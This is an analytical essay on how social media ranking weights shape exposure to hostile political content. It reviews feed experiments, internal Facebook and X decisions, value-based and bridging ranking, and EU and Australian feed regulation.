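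In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party. The study later appeared in *Science*. They moved hostile political posts in X's For You feed and left most of the ranking alone. Their browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

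The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, and that group saw 91 percent fewer of them than the comparison group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and the treatment group saw 23 percent more of them than the comparison group.

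Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm):

| When participants answered | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed, during the trial | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| In a survey after the trial | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the later effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. This makes two degrees sound larger because the national trend is slow. Nobody knows whether the effect would last or grow. The estimate of 2.11 degrees is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06.

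Anger and sadness changed too, by about four or five points out of 100, in answers that people gave while using the feed, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey after the trial. Most participants reported that the extension hadn't affected their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The paper found no statistically significant change in visits, likes or reposts when people saw fewer hostile posts. However, they liked 4.15 percent of posts instead of 4.96 percent and reposted 0.46 percent instead of 0.74 percent, relative falls of about 16 and 38 percent. These differences may be due to chance, since the sample was small for measuring them. The results therefore give only weak support to the paper's suggestion that platforms could demote hostile posts at little commercial cost. An engineer at a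 company that celebrates a gain of 0.13 percent would want a much larger test before accepting that conclusion.

The researchers also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Hostile posts in these feeds may therefore have ranked well largely because they were about politics, rather than because hostility itself drew engagement, as is usually assumed. If so, reducing the weight on replies or reposts might remove a lot of moderate political discussion along with the hostility.

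### Partisan recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a common claim in popular accounts of YouTube, that its recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" of ever more extreme videos. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site they had built to look and work like YouTube. This let them control the recommendations and give some participants more partisan choices than others. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, and then answered questions about their views.

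Liu and colleagues found no detectable polarising effect on attitudes from slanted recommendations. They used a laboratory version of a feed instead of YouTube itself, which let them control recommendations in a way no outsider can on the real site. The result is good evidence that one session of slanted recommendations rarely changes people's politics. It is much weaker evidence about someone who has watched for an hour a day since 2016. It also doesn't test YouTube's use of watch time, because the researchers set the slant themselves.

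### Why the results seem to clash

Some of these studies found that ranked feeds show angrier posts, and others found that removing the ranking did not change people's attitudes. These findings are largely compatible because the first concerns exposure and the second concerns attitudes. A new ranking changes exposure the next time the app loads. Attitudes also depend on family, work, television and years of earlier reading, so changing one feed may have little effect on them. The Meta experiments changed what people saw without changing their attitudes.

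Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party in a week, while Gauthier and colleagues found no such change after seven weeks. One likely reason is that the feeds changed by different amounts. Participants in the Piccardi trial saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, and the reranking extension removed about 15 of those. In the Gauthier trial, the ranked feed contained about 4 percentage points more political posts than the chronological one. For someone reading 158 posts a day, that is about six extra political posts, many of them probably civil.

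A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly argues that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The same researcher warns against generalising from people with very political feeds in the most heated part of an election. The timing of the survey may also matter, because Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the trial ended, when any effect of a week's reading would still be fresh.

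A study's findings also depend on which opinions it measures. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about party loyalty and feelings towards the parties, they would have reported that X's ranking had no political effect. They found an effect because they also asked about Trump and Ukraine, which were in the news that summer. Earlier studies that found no effect may have missed changes in opinions they didn't measure.

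All of these trials were short compared with the years people spend on a platform. A short trial can understate an effect that builds slowly, or overstate one that fades as people get used to a new feed. The anger in the reranking experiment had faded by the final survey. The accounts people followed during the X experiment would have kept shaping their feeds after it ended.

Short trials on individual users also don't measure how ranking affects the people who make posts. When BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make worse content, and parties in Poland and Spain turned to attacks, they were responding to how Facebook ranked posts for everyone. A trial that gives a few thousand readers a chronological feed leaves that incentive in place. Those readers get the same posts in a different order, including any written to provoke comments.

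This problem affects the audits too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes that if Twitter's ranking had taught people to write angrier tweets, its chronological baseline would contain those tweets as well. The measured difference between the two feeds would be smaller than the ranking's full effect. Similarly, the Meta experiments provide evidence about what happens when one person's ranking is removed, but not about what would happen to public discussion if everyone's were. A trial that randomised whole countries or publishers could come closer to answering that, but only a platform could run it.

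### From a whole ranking to a single weight

Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed removes every prediction and weight at once, along with posts from strangers, the rules that spread out authors and topics, and any special treatment of particular accounts. If people then see less anger, the cause could be the weight Twitter once gave replies (each counted as much as 27 likes), the way its software chose candidate posts, or both. Another set of weights might have produced a calm feed from the same predictions.

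The experiment on reshares removed posts that had reached people through resharing, so even it didn't test the weight on a reshare. Setting the weight on predicted reshares to zero would leave those posts eligible, and would also rank original posts lower if the user seemed likely to reshare them. Because the two changes would produce different feeds, a null result from the experiment can't show whether Facebook was right to give a significant reshare 30 points.

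For the same reason, the audit by Epstein and colleagues makes the reply weight a plausible cause but doesn't prove that it is one. To test that weight, X would have to randomly assign users different values of it, keep everything else the same, and compare both the posts they saw and their attitudes some months later. No outside study has done this. Facebook's internal finding that users saw less misinformation after it stopped counting angry reactions comes closer, but it covered only what users saw, not their attitudes, and other parts of the formula were changing at the time.

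An outsider would struggle to run such a trial even with a browser extension. Removing 91 percent of hostile posts warmed people's feelings about the other party by 2.11 degrees, and it took 727 participants to detect that. If a smaller reply weight removed 10 percent of hostile posts and the effect shrank in proportion, the effect would be 0.23 degrees. The required sample grows with the square of the reduction, so detecting an effect about nine times smaller would take about 83 times as many people, or roughly 60,000. The extension would also need X's predictions to recalculate each post's score, and X doesn't give those to outsiders.

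## Whether anyone chose these values

Nobody outside X can measure what its reply weight does to public discussion. Whether anyone chose that effect is a separate question, and leaked documents, company statements and court testimony are better evidence on it than experiments are. The argument that nobody did runs as follows:

1. Any set of weights favours some kinds of posts over others.
2. The reasons companies recorded for their weights concerned other things, such as minutes watched or how often people posted.
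3. A company has decided on an effect only if somebody with the power to change the weight considered that effect and accepted it.
4. So nobody decided which kinds of posts the weights would favour.

The arithmetic of ranking guarantees that weights favour something. The claim about reasons is less secure, because companies record some reasons and not others.

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as deciding. If a company decides on every effect it could have foreseen, it chose nearly all of them, but if it decides only on effects it wanted, it chose hardly any, since no published document shows anyone at Facebook wanting angrier politics. The standard in the list lies between the two. A town council that approves a bypass after reading a report on the noise has chosen the noise, even though it wanted only the road. If the council never asked about noise, it hasn't chosen it, though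 residents may fairly call the council careless.

An effect that nobody chose at first can become a choice later if the people in charge learn what the weight does and leave it unchanged.

### Four cases

| What happened | Closest example |
|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the effect | YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012, as far as news and politics are concerned |
| Someone warned, but nobody decided | Facebook's weight on emoji reactions in 2017 |
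| The company decided on another measure | MSI at its launch in 2018, and probably X's changes to the "not interested" penalty |
| The company knew of the effect and kept it | Equal emoji weights after late 2019, and downstream MSI after April 2020 |

A single change can belong in several rows because it can have several effects. YouTube switched to watch time partly to take views away from misleading videos, so it chose that effect outright. It seems not to have foreseen the effect on news and politics, though the only sign of this is that its public posts don't mention it, which is weak evidence.

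The emoji weight is the clearest example of a warning without a decision, because the published documents don't show anyone taking the devil's-advocate message to a person who could settle the question. Facebook already had evidence linking angry reactions to misinformation when it rejected the late 2019 proposal to treat emoji differently, so it knowingly left the effect in place until the cuts of 2020.

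Facebook launched MSI to get people posting and commenting again, and judged it by whether they did. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. On his account, nobody foresaw the effect on political argument. But the earlier warning about emoji had described much the same mechanism, so Facebook probably based its decision on posting and commenting without checking the effect on political argument.

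In a memo after BuzzFeed's complaint, a data scientist called MSI's side effects "an increasing liability". In April 2019 another reported that political operatives and publishers said they relied more on negativity and sensationalism because the ranking favoured reshares. A year later, Zuckerberg declined to widen the cut in downstream MSI that Facebook had begun making for civic and health posts, and in a few countries including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

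X's revisions are the hardest to classify as deliberate value choices or not, because the public code shows each new number but not what the people who set it knew. The stepwise increases in the penalty for "not interested" look like the results of live tests. Narayanan, writing about the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observed that only Twitter could know how much its multiplier for paying subscribers changed their reach, and only if it had tested this. The same is true of the effects of X's later weights.

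Bier said that the reply predictor did the most to spread ragebait, which implies that X had found this out by then. He didn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether X knew about the effect while it kept the old weight. The bonus for mutual follows was an ordinary, deliberate choice, since Bier named the effect X wanted from it. It therefore doesn't fit any of the four cases.

### How a launch test decides

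A company can end up with a decision that none of its employees made. In his essay on recommendation algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan traces this to two principles that he thinks guide Facebook's engineers. First, the engineers try to be neutral, treating all content alike unless it breaks the rules or comes close. Second, they defer to the algorithm, assuming that if users want more of something, it will show up in the data. They therefore "don't have to have a point of view" about what to amplify.

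The plaintiff's lawyer in the Los Angeles trial showed jurors an internal Meta remark that the algorithm was tuned for engagement "in a maximally principle-less way", according to *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The article doesn't give the remark's author or date, so it is evidence only that at least one insider saw the system this way.

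Companies apply these principles through A/B tests. Stray and colleagues, a group that includes staff from Meta, Google and Spotify, write that product teams typically choose the metrics. If a change raises one metric and lowers another, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. The group warns that little of this process is publicly documented. An effect that nobody measures comes up in the negotiation only if someone raises it without numbers.

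Suppose a team wants to raise the weight on comments. It tries the new weight for a week on two million users and compares them with two million on the old one. The company launches any change that brings a statistically significant rise in comments without reducing visits. All the figures here are invented:

| Weekly total | Old weight | New weight | Change | Does the company measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
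| Comments | 4,000,000 | 4,020,000 | +0.5% | Yes |
| Visits | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Hostile comments | 400,000 | 460,000 | +15% | No |
| All other comments | 3,600,000 | 3,560,000 | −1.1% | No |

The average user goes from 2.00 comments a week to 2.01. If weekly comments per user have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.004. The rise of 0.01 is two and a half times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Visits are flat, and the change passes.

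The net gain in comments came from 60,000 more hostile comments and 40,000 fewer others. Nobody approved the 15 percent rise in hostile comments, because nobody saw it. The engineer suggested a number, the analyst reported both results correctly, and the manager applied the usual rule.

Repeating the process makes the problem worse. Each test compares a new version only with the one just before it, so small changes add up and no single test measures the total. Five launches like this one would raise comments by about 2.5 percent and double the number of hostile comments.

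A short trial also doesn't show how publishers will respond. Suppose the trial covers 1 percent of users, and the new weight gives an angry article 20 percent more readers among them. The article's total audience rises by 0.2 percent, which the publisher probably doesn't notice. After the launch, the publisher sees the full 20 percent increase and has a reason to publish more articles like that one.

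The change would have failed if the company had counted hostile comments and limited their increase. Stray and colleagues describe such limits, called guardrails, which teams use to stop later changes from undoing an earlier improvement. To set that limit, someone would have had to define a hostile comment and decide how many more were acceptable, which would have been an explicit value decision.

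### Targets and the problem of many hands

Somebody also has to choose what the tests measure, and court testimony from 2026 indicates that this can be the chief executive. In a 2015 email, Mark Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time people spent by 12 percent. Questioned about it in Los Angeles, he said that Meta used to give teams goals for time spent and no longer did, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg has his day in court* (2026). Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that he presented the change as his own decision.

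How far he removed it is less clear. Jurors saw later "milestones" that projected daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable. Luciano-Adams notes that most of the documents about time dated from 2017 or 2018. But in a 2022 performance review, Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, described his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". The milestones were projections rather than orders, but a manager who reports his success in time spent has much the same reasons to increase it as one who has been told to.

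The plaintiff's lawyer made a similar point about YouTube. According to The Star, he told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price and showed Goodrow internal documents indicating that engagement was a priority. Goodrow answered that YouTube would see endless scrolling as a failure of its recommendations.

None of this reported testimony names a person who set a ranking weight. Executives chose the broad measures, and many other people helped turn those choices into the numbers in the formula. Engineers build the model that predicts comments, data scientists propose how much weight a comment should get, and product managers choose the launch metrics, after which publishers write whatever does well.

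The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. When many people contribute to a policy, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected automatically blaming whoever is in charge, and also blaming the organisation as a whole, which tends to leave no individual answerable.

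In a March 2018 memo, Alex Stamos, Facebook's departing security chief, blamed the company's problems on "tens of thousands of small decisions" made over a decade, under incentives that didn't account for the threats it faced by 2018. He warned colleagues against believing that arguments between a handful of people had caused those problems. Fleishman (2018), in *Facebook Must ‘Pick Sides’ When Confronting Moral Issues, Departing Security Chief Says*, reports that Stamos wanted Facebook to reward staff for not launching a feature when that was the wiser choice. The launch rule in the invented test instead rewards a team for every change that passes.

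Arturo Béjar, who worked on safety at Meta for eight years, came close to the opposite view in August 2026, when he testified for a group of states that had sued the company. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports him saying that Zuckerberg had created a culture that made it "practically impossible" to deliver features for users' safety and well-being, and that only Zuckerberg could have changed it. Meta denied the states' allegations. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a judge approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states, but the settlement doesn't establish whether Béjar was right. His testimony was also about protections for teenagers, not the weight given to a comment.

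Under Thompson's approach, both men could be right. Thousands of employees may each have made a small contribution without knowing the combined effect, while one person had the authority to change what the company rewarded. An engineer who worked on the emoji weight without seeing the devil's-advocate message could plead ignorance, but a colleague who read it, agreed and moved on could not use that excuse.

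### Bias that emerges in use

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems* helps explain how a group of people can produce an effect that none of them chose. Some bias comes from the makers' attitudes or the society around them, and some comes from technical limitations. A third kind, which they call emergent bias, appears only after people start using the finished system, because the users or their values differ from what the designers assumed, or because society has since learned something new.

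The emoji weight fits this description, because political figures learned to exploit the angry reaction once it was in use. Narayanan gives the reshare weight as another example. He presumes that Facebook set it high to find posts about to go viral and spread them further. Facebook recognised the harm and cut the weight to 1.5 in 2020, but it left the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks this change may also have backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he notes that only further internal documents could confirm it.

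He concludes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms, because they are trying to steer an extremely complex system with only a few settings. If so, nobody at Facebook chose the tone of Polish politics. But the difficulty of predicting effects is less of an excuse once similar effects have been seen. By April 2019 Facebook's own researchers had reported that political parties rewrote their posts to suit the ranking, so the company had reason to expect that the next change would also alter what people wrote.

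### Growth as a chosen value

Critics can answer that growth is itself a value and that companies chose it knowingly. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy argue that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention the companies sell. In their view, companies therefore build feeds to be good for advertisers first and users second.

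Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) that Meta's pursuit of engagement is hardly in dispute. He thought the court had to decide whether Meta had intentionally addicted its users, and whether its efforts had caused the harm in ways the law recognises. Similarly, a company can choose to pursue growth without choosing which posts its recommender favours.

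The goal of growth alone doesn't determine which posts a platform favours. YouTube pursued growth through watch time and favoured videos that held people for a long time, while Facebook pursued it through comments and favoured posts that started arguments. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, its users were as active as before. The positive weight on anger had apparently done little for growth, so caution or neglect is a better explanation for keeping it than a wish to grow.

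In other cases, the critics are clearly right. Narayanan describes how Facebook used surveys to train a model to recognise posts that people considered "bad for the world". The first successful version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker one. Facebook had measured both effects and accepted more objectionable posts to get more visits.

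### Users' behaviour and the chronological feed

Companies often reply that people write the angry posts and other people click on them, so the weights merely reflect what users do. Goodrow made this argument in 2012, when he credited users with defeating misleading thumbnails. Narayanan objects to choosing between blaming users and blaming the algorithm, because each responds to the other. The weights can't create an angry post, but the same users with the same habits will see different posts if a comment counts for 30 points instead of 1. If the Polish party that blamed MSI for its negative turn described its reasons accurately, the weights also affect what people post.

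In an internal post of March 2020 called "Facebook and Responsibility", a Facebook employee argued that the company was always at least partly responsible for harmful experiences on News Feed. The employee accepted that users help to determine what they see by choosing whom to follow, but wrote that the ranking scores were "ultimately under our control". The employee concluded that this responsibility was inherent in ranking and didn't depend on any flaw in the system. Amnesty International quotes the post, which was one employee's view and not company policy, in a report on Meta's part in the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

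Narayanan points out that a company doesn't get a neutral feed by dropping its weights and showing the newest posts first. Accounts with a large audience still gain more followers, and users still prefer some groups of people to others. A chronological feed also rewards posting often. If someone follows two accounts, one that posts 20 times a day and one that posts once, a day's feed holds 20 posts from the first and 1 from the second, whichever they value more.

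Facebook's staff had debated the merits of ranking too. In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron and colleagues published, an employee answered "Probably" and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous". Usage dropped at once wherever Facebook switched ranking off. But the employee also argued that ranking had discouraged personal sharing by changing what it meant to add a friend. People could accept almost anyone, because the feed would rarely show them posts from friends who didn't interest them. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

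These points mean that a chronological feed cannot serve as a neutral standard for judging whether other feeds are biased. They do not weaken the argument about choice, because that argument already assumes that every ranking favours something. A chronological feed does have the advantage that users can work out why a post appeared.

### Keeping a weight after a warning

Keeping a weight becomes a decision when somebody who can change it receives a warning backed by evidence and has a practical alternative. The employee who wrote about responsibility went further, writing that "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed". Taken literally, this would mean that Facebook chose every one of its weights again each day. But a company with thousands of settings can't reconsider them all daily, and its staff will predict many harms that never happen.

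Zuckerberg's response in April 2020 meets this standard, though the devil's-advocate message about emoji does not. He had the authority, Stepanov's team had results from early tests, and Facebook was already using a version of the change.

He decided that reducing false or divisive posts was not worth a material loss of MSI. There is no sign that he wanted such posts to spread, but under the standard in the argument's third step, his decision counts as choosing their spread, much as the council chose the noise.

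The date a company learned of an effect therefore matters a great deal, and companies seldom disclose it. In a May 2022 letter, Amnesty International asked Meta when it first learned of the risks of its ranking and recommendation algorithms. Meta replied but didn't answer that question.

Backstrom, the Facebook vice president in charge of ranking, argued to Hagey and Horwitz that any optimisation gets exploited in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. That team had made the proposal that Zuckerberg declined to adopt broadly in April 2020.

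## Attempts to set ranking goals on purpose

In most of the cases described so far, people learned what a weight favoured only after it had been in use for months. Some researchers, companies and governments have tried to decide first what a feed should favour and then build the ranking to match, though they disagree about who should decide.

### Sliders for nineteen values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users of X weight values instead of likes and replies. They used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The ranking score is the usual weighted sum, with these value scores in place of engagement predictions.

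Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. An appeal for a sick neighbour, rated 5 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 5. A colleague's post about a promotion, rated 2 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores 2 − 3 = −1. A user who set achievement to 1 and everything else to 0 would see the promotion post first, because it would score 6 and the appeal would score 0.

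The model's labels are about as good as one person's judgement. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated, the model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single human rater's differed by 1.07. However, the scale gives 0 both to posts that attack a value and to posts unrelated to it. A user who gives tradition more weight can raise posts that praise it but can't push posts that attack it below unrelated ones.

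In the first experiment, 141 US users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's For You feed and built two short feeds from them, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value in 76.1 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Fifty-two participants got all four of their trials right, compared with about 9 expected from guessing. The success rate was 89.7 percent for caring but 47.1 percent, no better than chance, for a value defined as avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

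In the second experiment, 250 users moved the sliders themselves. Some could change only one, others up to five, and others all 19. They recognised their own feed in 63.4 percent of trials overall, with 72.6 percent when they had changed one slider and 61.5 percent when they had changed more. Recognition dropped when users changed a second slider, and changing more made little further difference. Neither experiment tested whether people would rather use the feed they had built, and both lasted a single session.

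For the 47 people who could move every slider, the researchers compared the new order of posts with X's order using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of posts two rankings order the same way. The average was 0.06, which means the two rankings put about 53 percent of pairs in the same order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone can't support that, since sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a figure near zero. The content of the two feeds is better evidence. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's order, while people's own settings gave the largest boost to posts about the welfare of others.

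A user could also set every opposing value to −1 and build an echo chamber. Milli and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked tweets by stated preference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person can move a value from what other people see, or mixing in posts that express other values but have broad appeal. The company would then have to choose the limit or the mixture.

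Instagram's and Facebook's 2026 topic controls let a user ask for more football or less dieting advice, which changes the subjects in the feed but not the weights. An argument about a referee can still rank first among the football posts if it is likely to draw more comments than a match report.

With value sliders, the user chooses the weights, but the company still chooses the list of values, the model that labels posts, the posts available to rank and the sliders' starting positions. If every slider starts at 0, all posts tie, and the researchers' system then keeps the engagement order. Most people would probably leave the sliders there. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what staff from seven large platforms reported at a workshop. At most of the platforms, only a few percent of users used any ranking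 control other than following accounts. One platform had raised participation as much as tenfold by prompting people or making controls easier to find.

### Quality scores and survey answers

Because so few people change their settings, the signals a company uses by default matter more. Cunningham and colleagues discuss two that don't measure engagement. The first is a quality score, which is the same for every viewer and comes from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or simple rules. The second is an item survey, in which the company asks a sample of users about one post, for example whether it was worth their time. It then ranks posts partly by predicted answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings.

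Two cases in the paper suggest that favouring quality can cost engagement at first and gain it later:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Lower activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |

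The second row probably describes the same demotion as Goodrow's 2021 post, but shows an early loss as well as the gain he reported. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch. Teams looking only at engagement over that period might have dropped Facebook's quality terms and rejected YouTube's demotion, and both decisions would have reduced long-term use.

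These are only two cases, and both come from the companies' own records. The paper's authors, several of whom worked at platforms, say openly that they believe these signals have unrealised potential. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with people staying longer, but the authors knew of no clear public evidence of this.

Surveys are also hard to extend to a whole feed. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained only about 4 percent of the variation in actual answers. Weak predictions can still change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent.

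Choosing how to word a survey question can also be a value decision. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask users whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. The decision then appears to come from users, although the company made it by choosing the question.

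Surveys that ask people about their lives in general are even less useful to companies for choosing weights. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the MSI ranking with a group it had kept off the recent changes for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, although Zuckerberg had cited research on well-being when he announced MSI. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Effects that small may still matter, but few companies could detect them in time to choose a weight.

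More recent evidence suggests that better content doesn't always please users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of US volunteers from September 2024 to February 2025. One version added news on topics suited to each person, from 95 credible and politically varied sources, until news made up as much as 15 percent of the feed. These participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media than the comparison group (by 0.068 standard deviations) and showed no significant gain in news knowledge, but their hostility towards the other party fell slightly. Whether a company kept this change would therefore depend on whether it judged the change by user satisfaction or by polarisation.

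### Approval from both sides

A post can collect a great many likes from one political side and none from the other. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of. X uses it for Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. In simplified form, the published method predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

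The software estimates all four quantities from the pattern of ratings, and nobody has to state a party. It then scores the note by its general appeal alone. Suppose that 900 left-leaning people (viewpoint −1) and 100 right-leaning people (viewpoint +1) rate two notes, and that all of them are equally generous:

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | General appeal |
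|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.50 |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |

Note A wins a simple vote because most of the raters lean left. The formula gives it a slant of −0.4, which accounts for its support of 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 on the left and 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 on the right. Note B has no slant and more general appeal, so it ranks first.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two company studies to support the idea. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes chosen this way were more helpful and better at correcting false information. Facebook found in 2020 that comments were much better when a politically mixed audience had engaged with them. Both studies tested short replies to a post rather than a whole feed.

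The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did test whole feeds, with 9,386 people and five ranking rules:

| Rule | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Raise posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Raise those posts and lower insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | Not significant |
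| Replace political posts with ones that both parties should like | Not significant |
| Add credible news | −0.044 |
| All five together | −0.027 |

The fourth rule, Diverse Approval, is the closest to ranking by approval across parties. A language model predicted whether an average Republican and an average Democrat would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from real people. It was the only one of the five rules that appeared to reduce time on X. All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but the study wasn't large enough to establish which rule worked best. It therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from cross-party approval, but the evidence for using such approval in a feed is weaker than the evidence for using it on notes.

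Across all five rules, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This was partly because people cooled towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes and passed only the usual 5 percent significance threshold, so chance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a single planned test. But Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar size, which makes the result easier to believe.

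Stray and colleagues argue that companies could adopt such rules without losing much engagement. Participants spent 19 more seconds a day on X, but 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. For someone who uses Facebook for 20 minutes a day, 22 seconds is nearly 2 percent of that time, and companies reject changes over much smaller losses. The argument is therefore stronger for X than for Facebook.

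The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it couldn't change what publishers and politicians wrote. The researchers expect larger effects if a platform applied such a rule to everyone, because writers would gain from appealing to both sides. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible given how BuzzFeed and the Polish party described their response to MSI.

Whoever sets up a bridging system chooses which divide to bridge. A rule built around Republicans and Democrats does not address a conflict between two religions. Choosing which qualities to reward is another value decision. Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped pay for the first two versions in the table, built the software that scores compassion and moral outrage. A penalty on outrage lowers the ranking of insults, but also of a report of a massacre that makes people rightly angry. Facebook's staff had raised the same objection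 about the angry emoji. A cause that most people on both sides oppose will also rank low, however good its arguments are.

### Disclosure and a choice of feed

Governments have mostly required companies to explain their rankings or offer another feed, rather than regulating the weights themselves. The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, does both. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some matter more than others. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to work out someone's interests.

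Neither article requires companies to disclose numerical weights. A company can say that comments count more than likes without revealing whether they count 5 or 30 times as much. A feed without profiling also doesn't have to be chronological, since it could show everyone the most popular posts.

The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking. Two months earlier, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a Dutch court had ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easy way to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal. Such an option is of little use if it resets at every visit or if people don't know about it. The Next Web's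 *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* points out that in Europe nobody has to tell users that the right exists.

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells had described its feed rules in September. Under their plan, set out in *My feed, My Way*, platforms must notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed, either personalised recommendations or posts from the accounts they follow. The September draft required platforms to repeat the question from time to time.

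The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports that the draft law fell short of what the Greens and safety advocates had asked for, which was a default feed with no recommendations unless users turned them on. The government later needed the Greens' votes in the upper house, but according to So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, the law as passed gives users an option to turn algorithms off. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) adds that choosing a feed of followed accounts determines whose posts appear but not their order. A platform might therefore still sort posts from friends by predicted comments.

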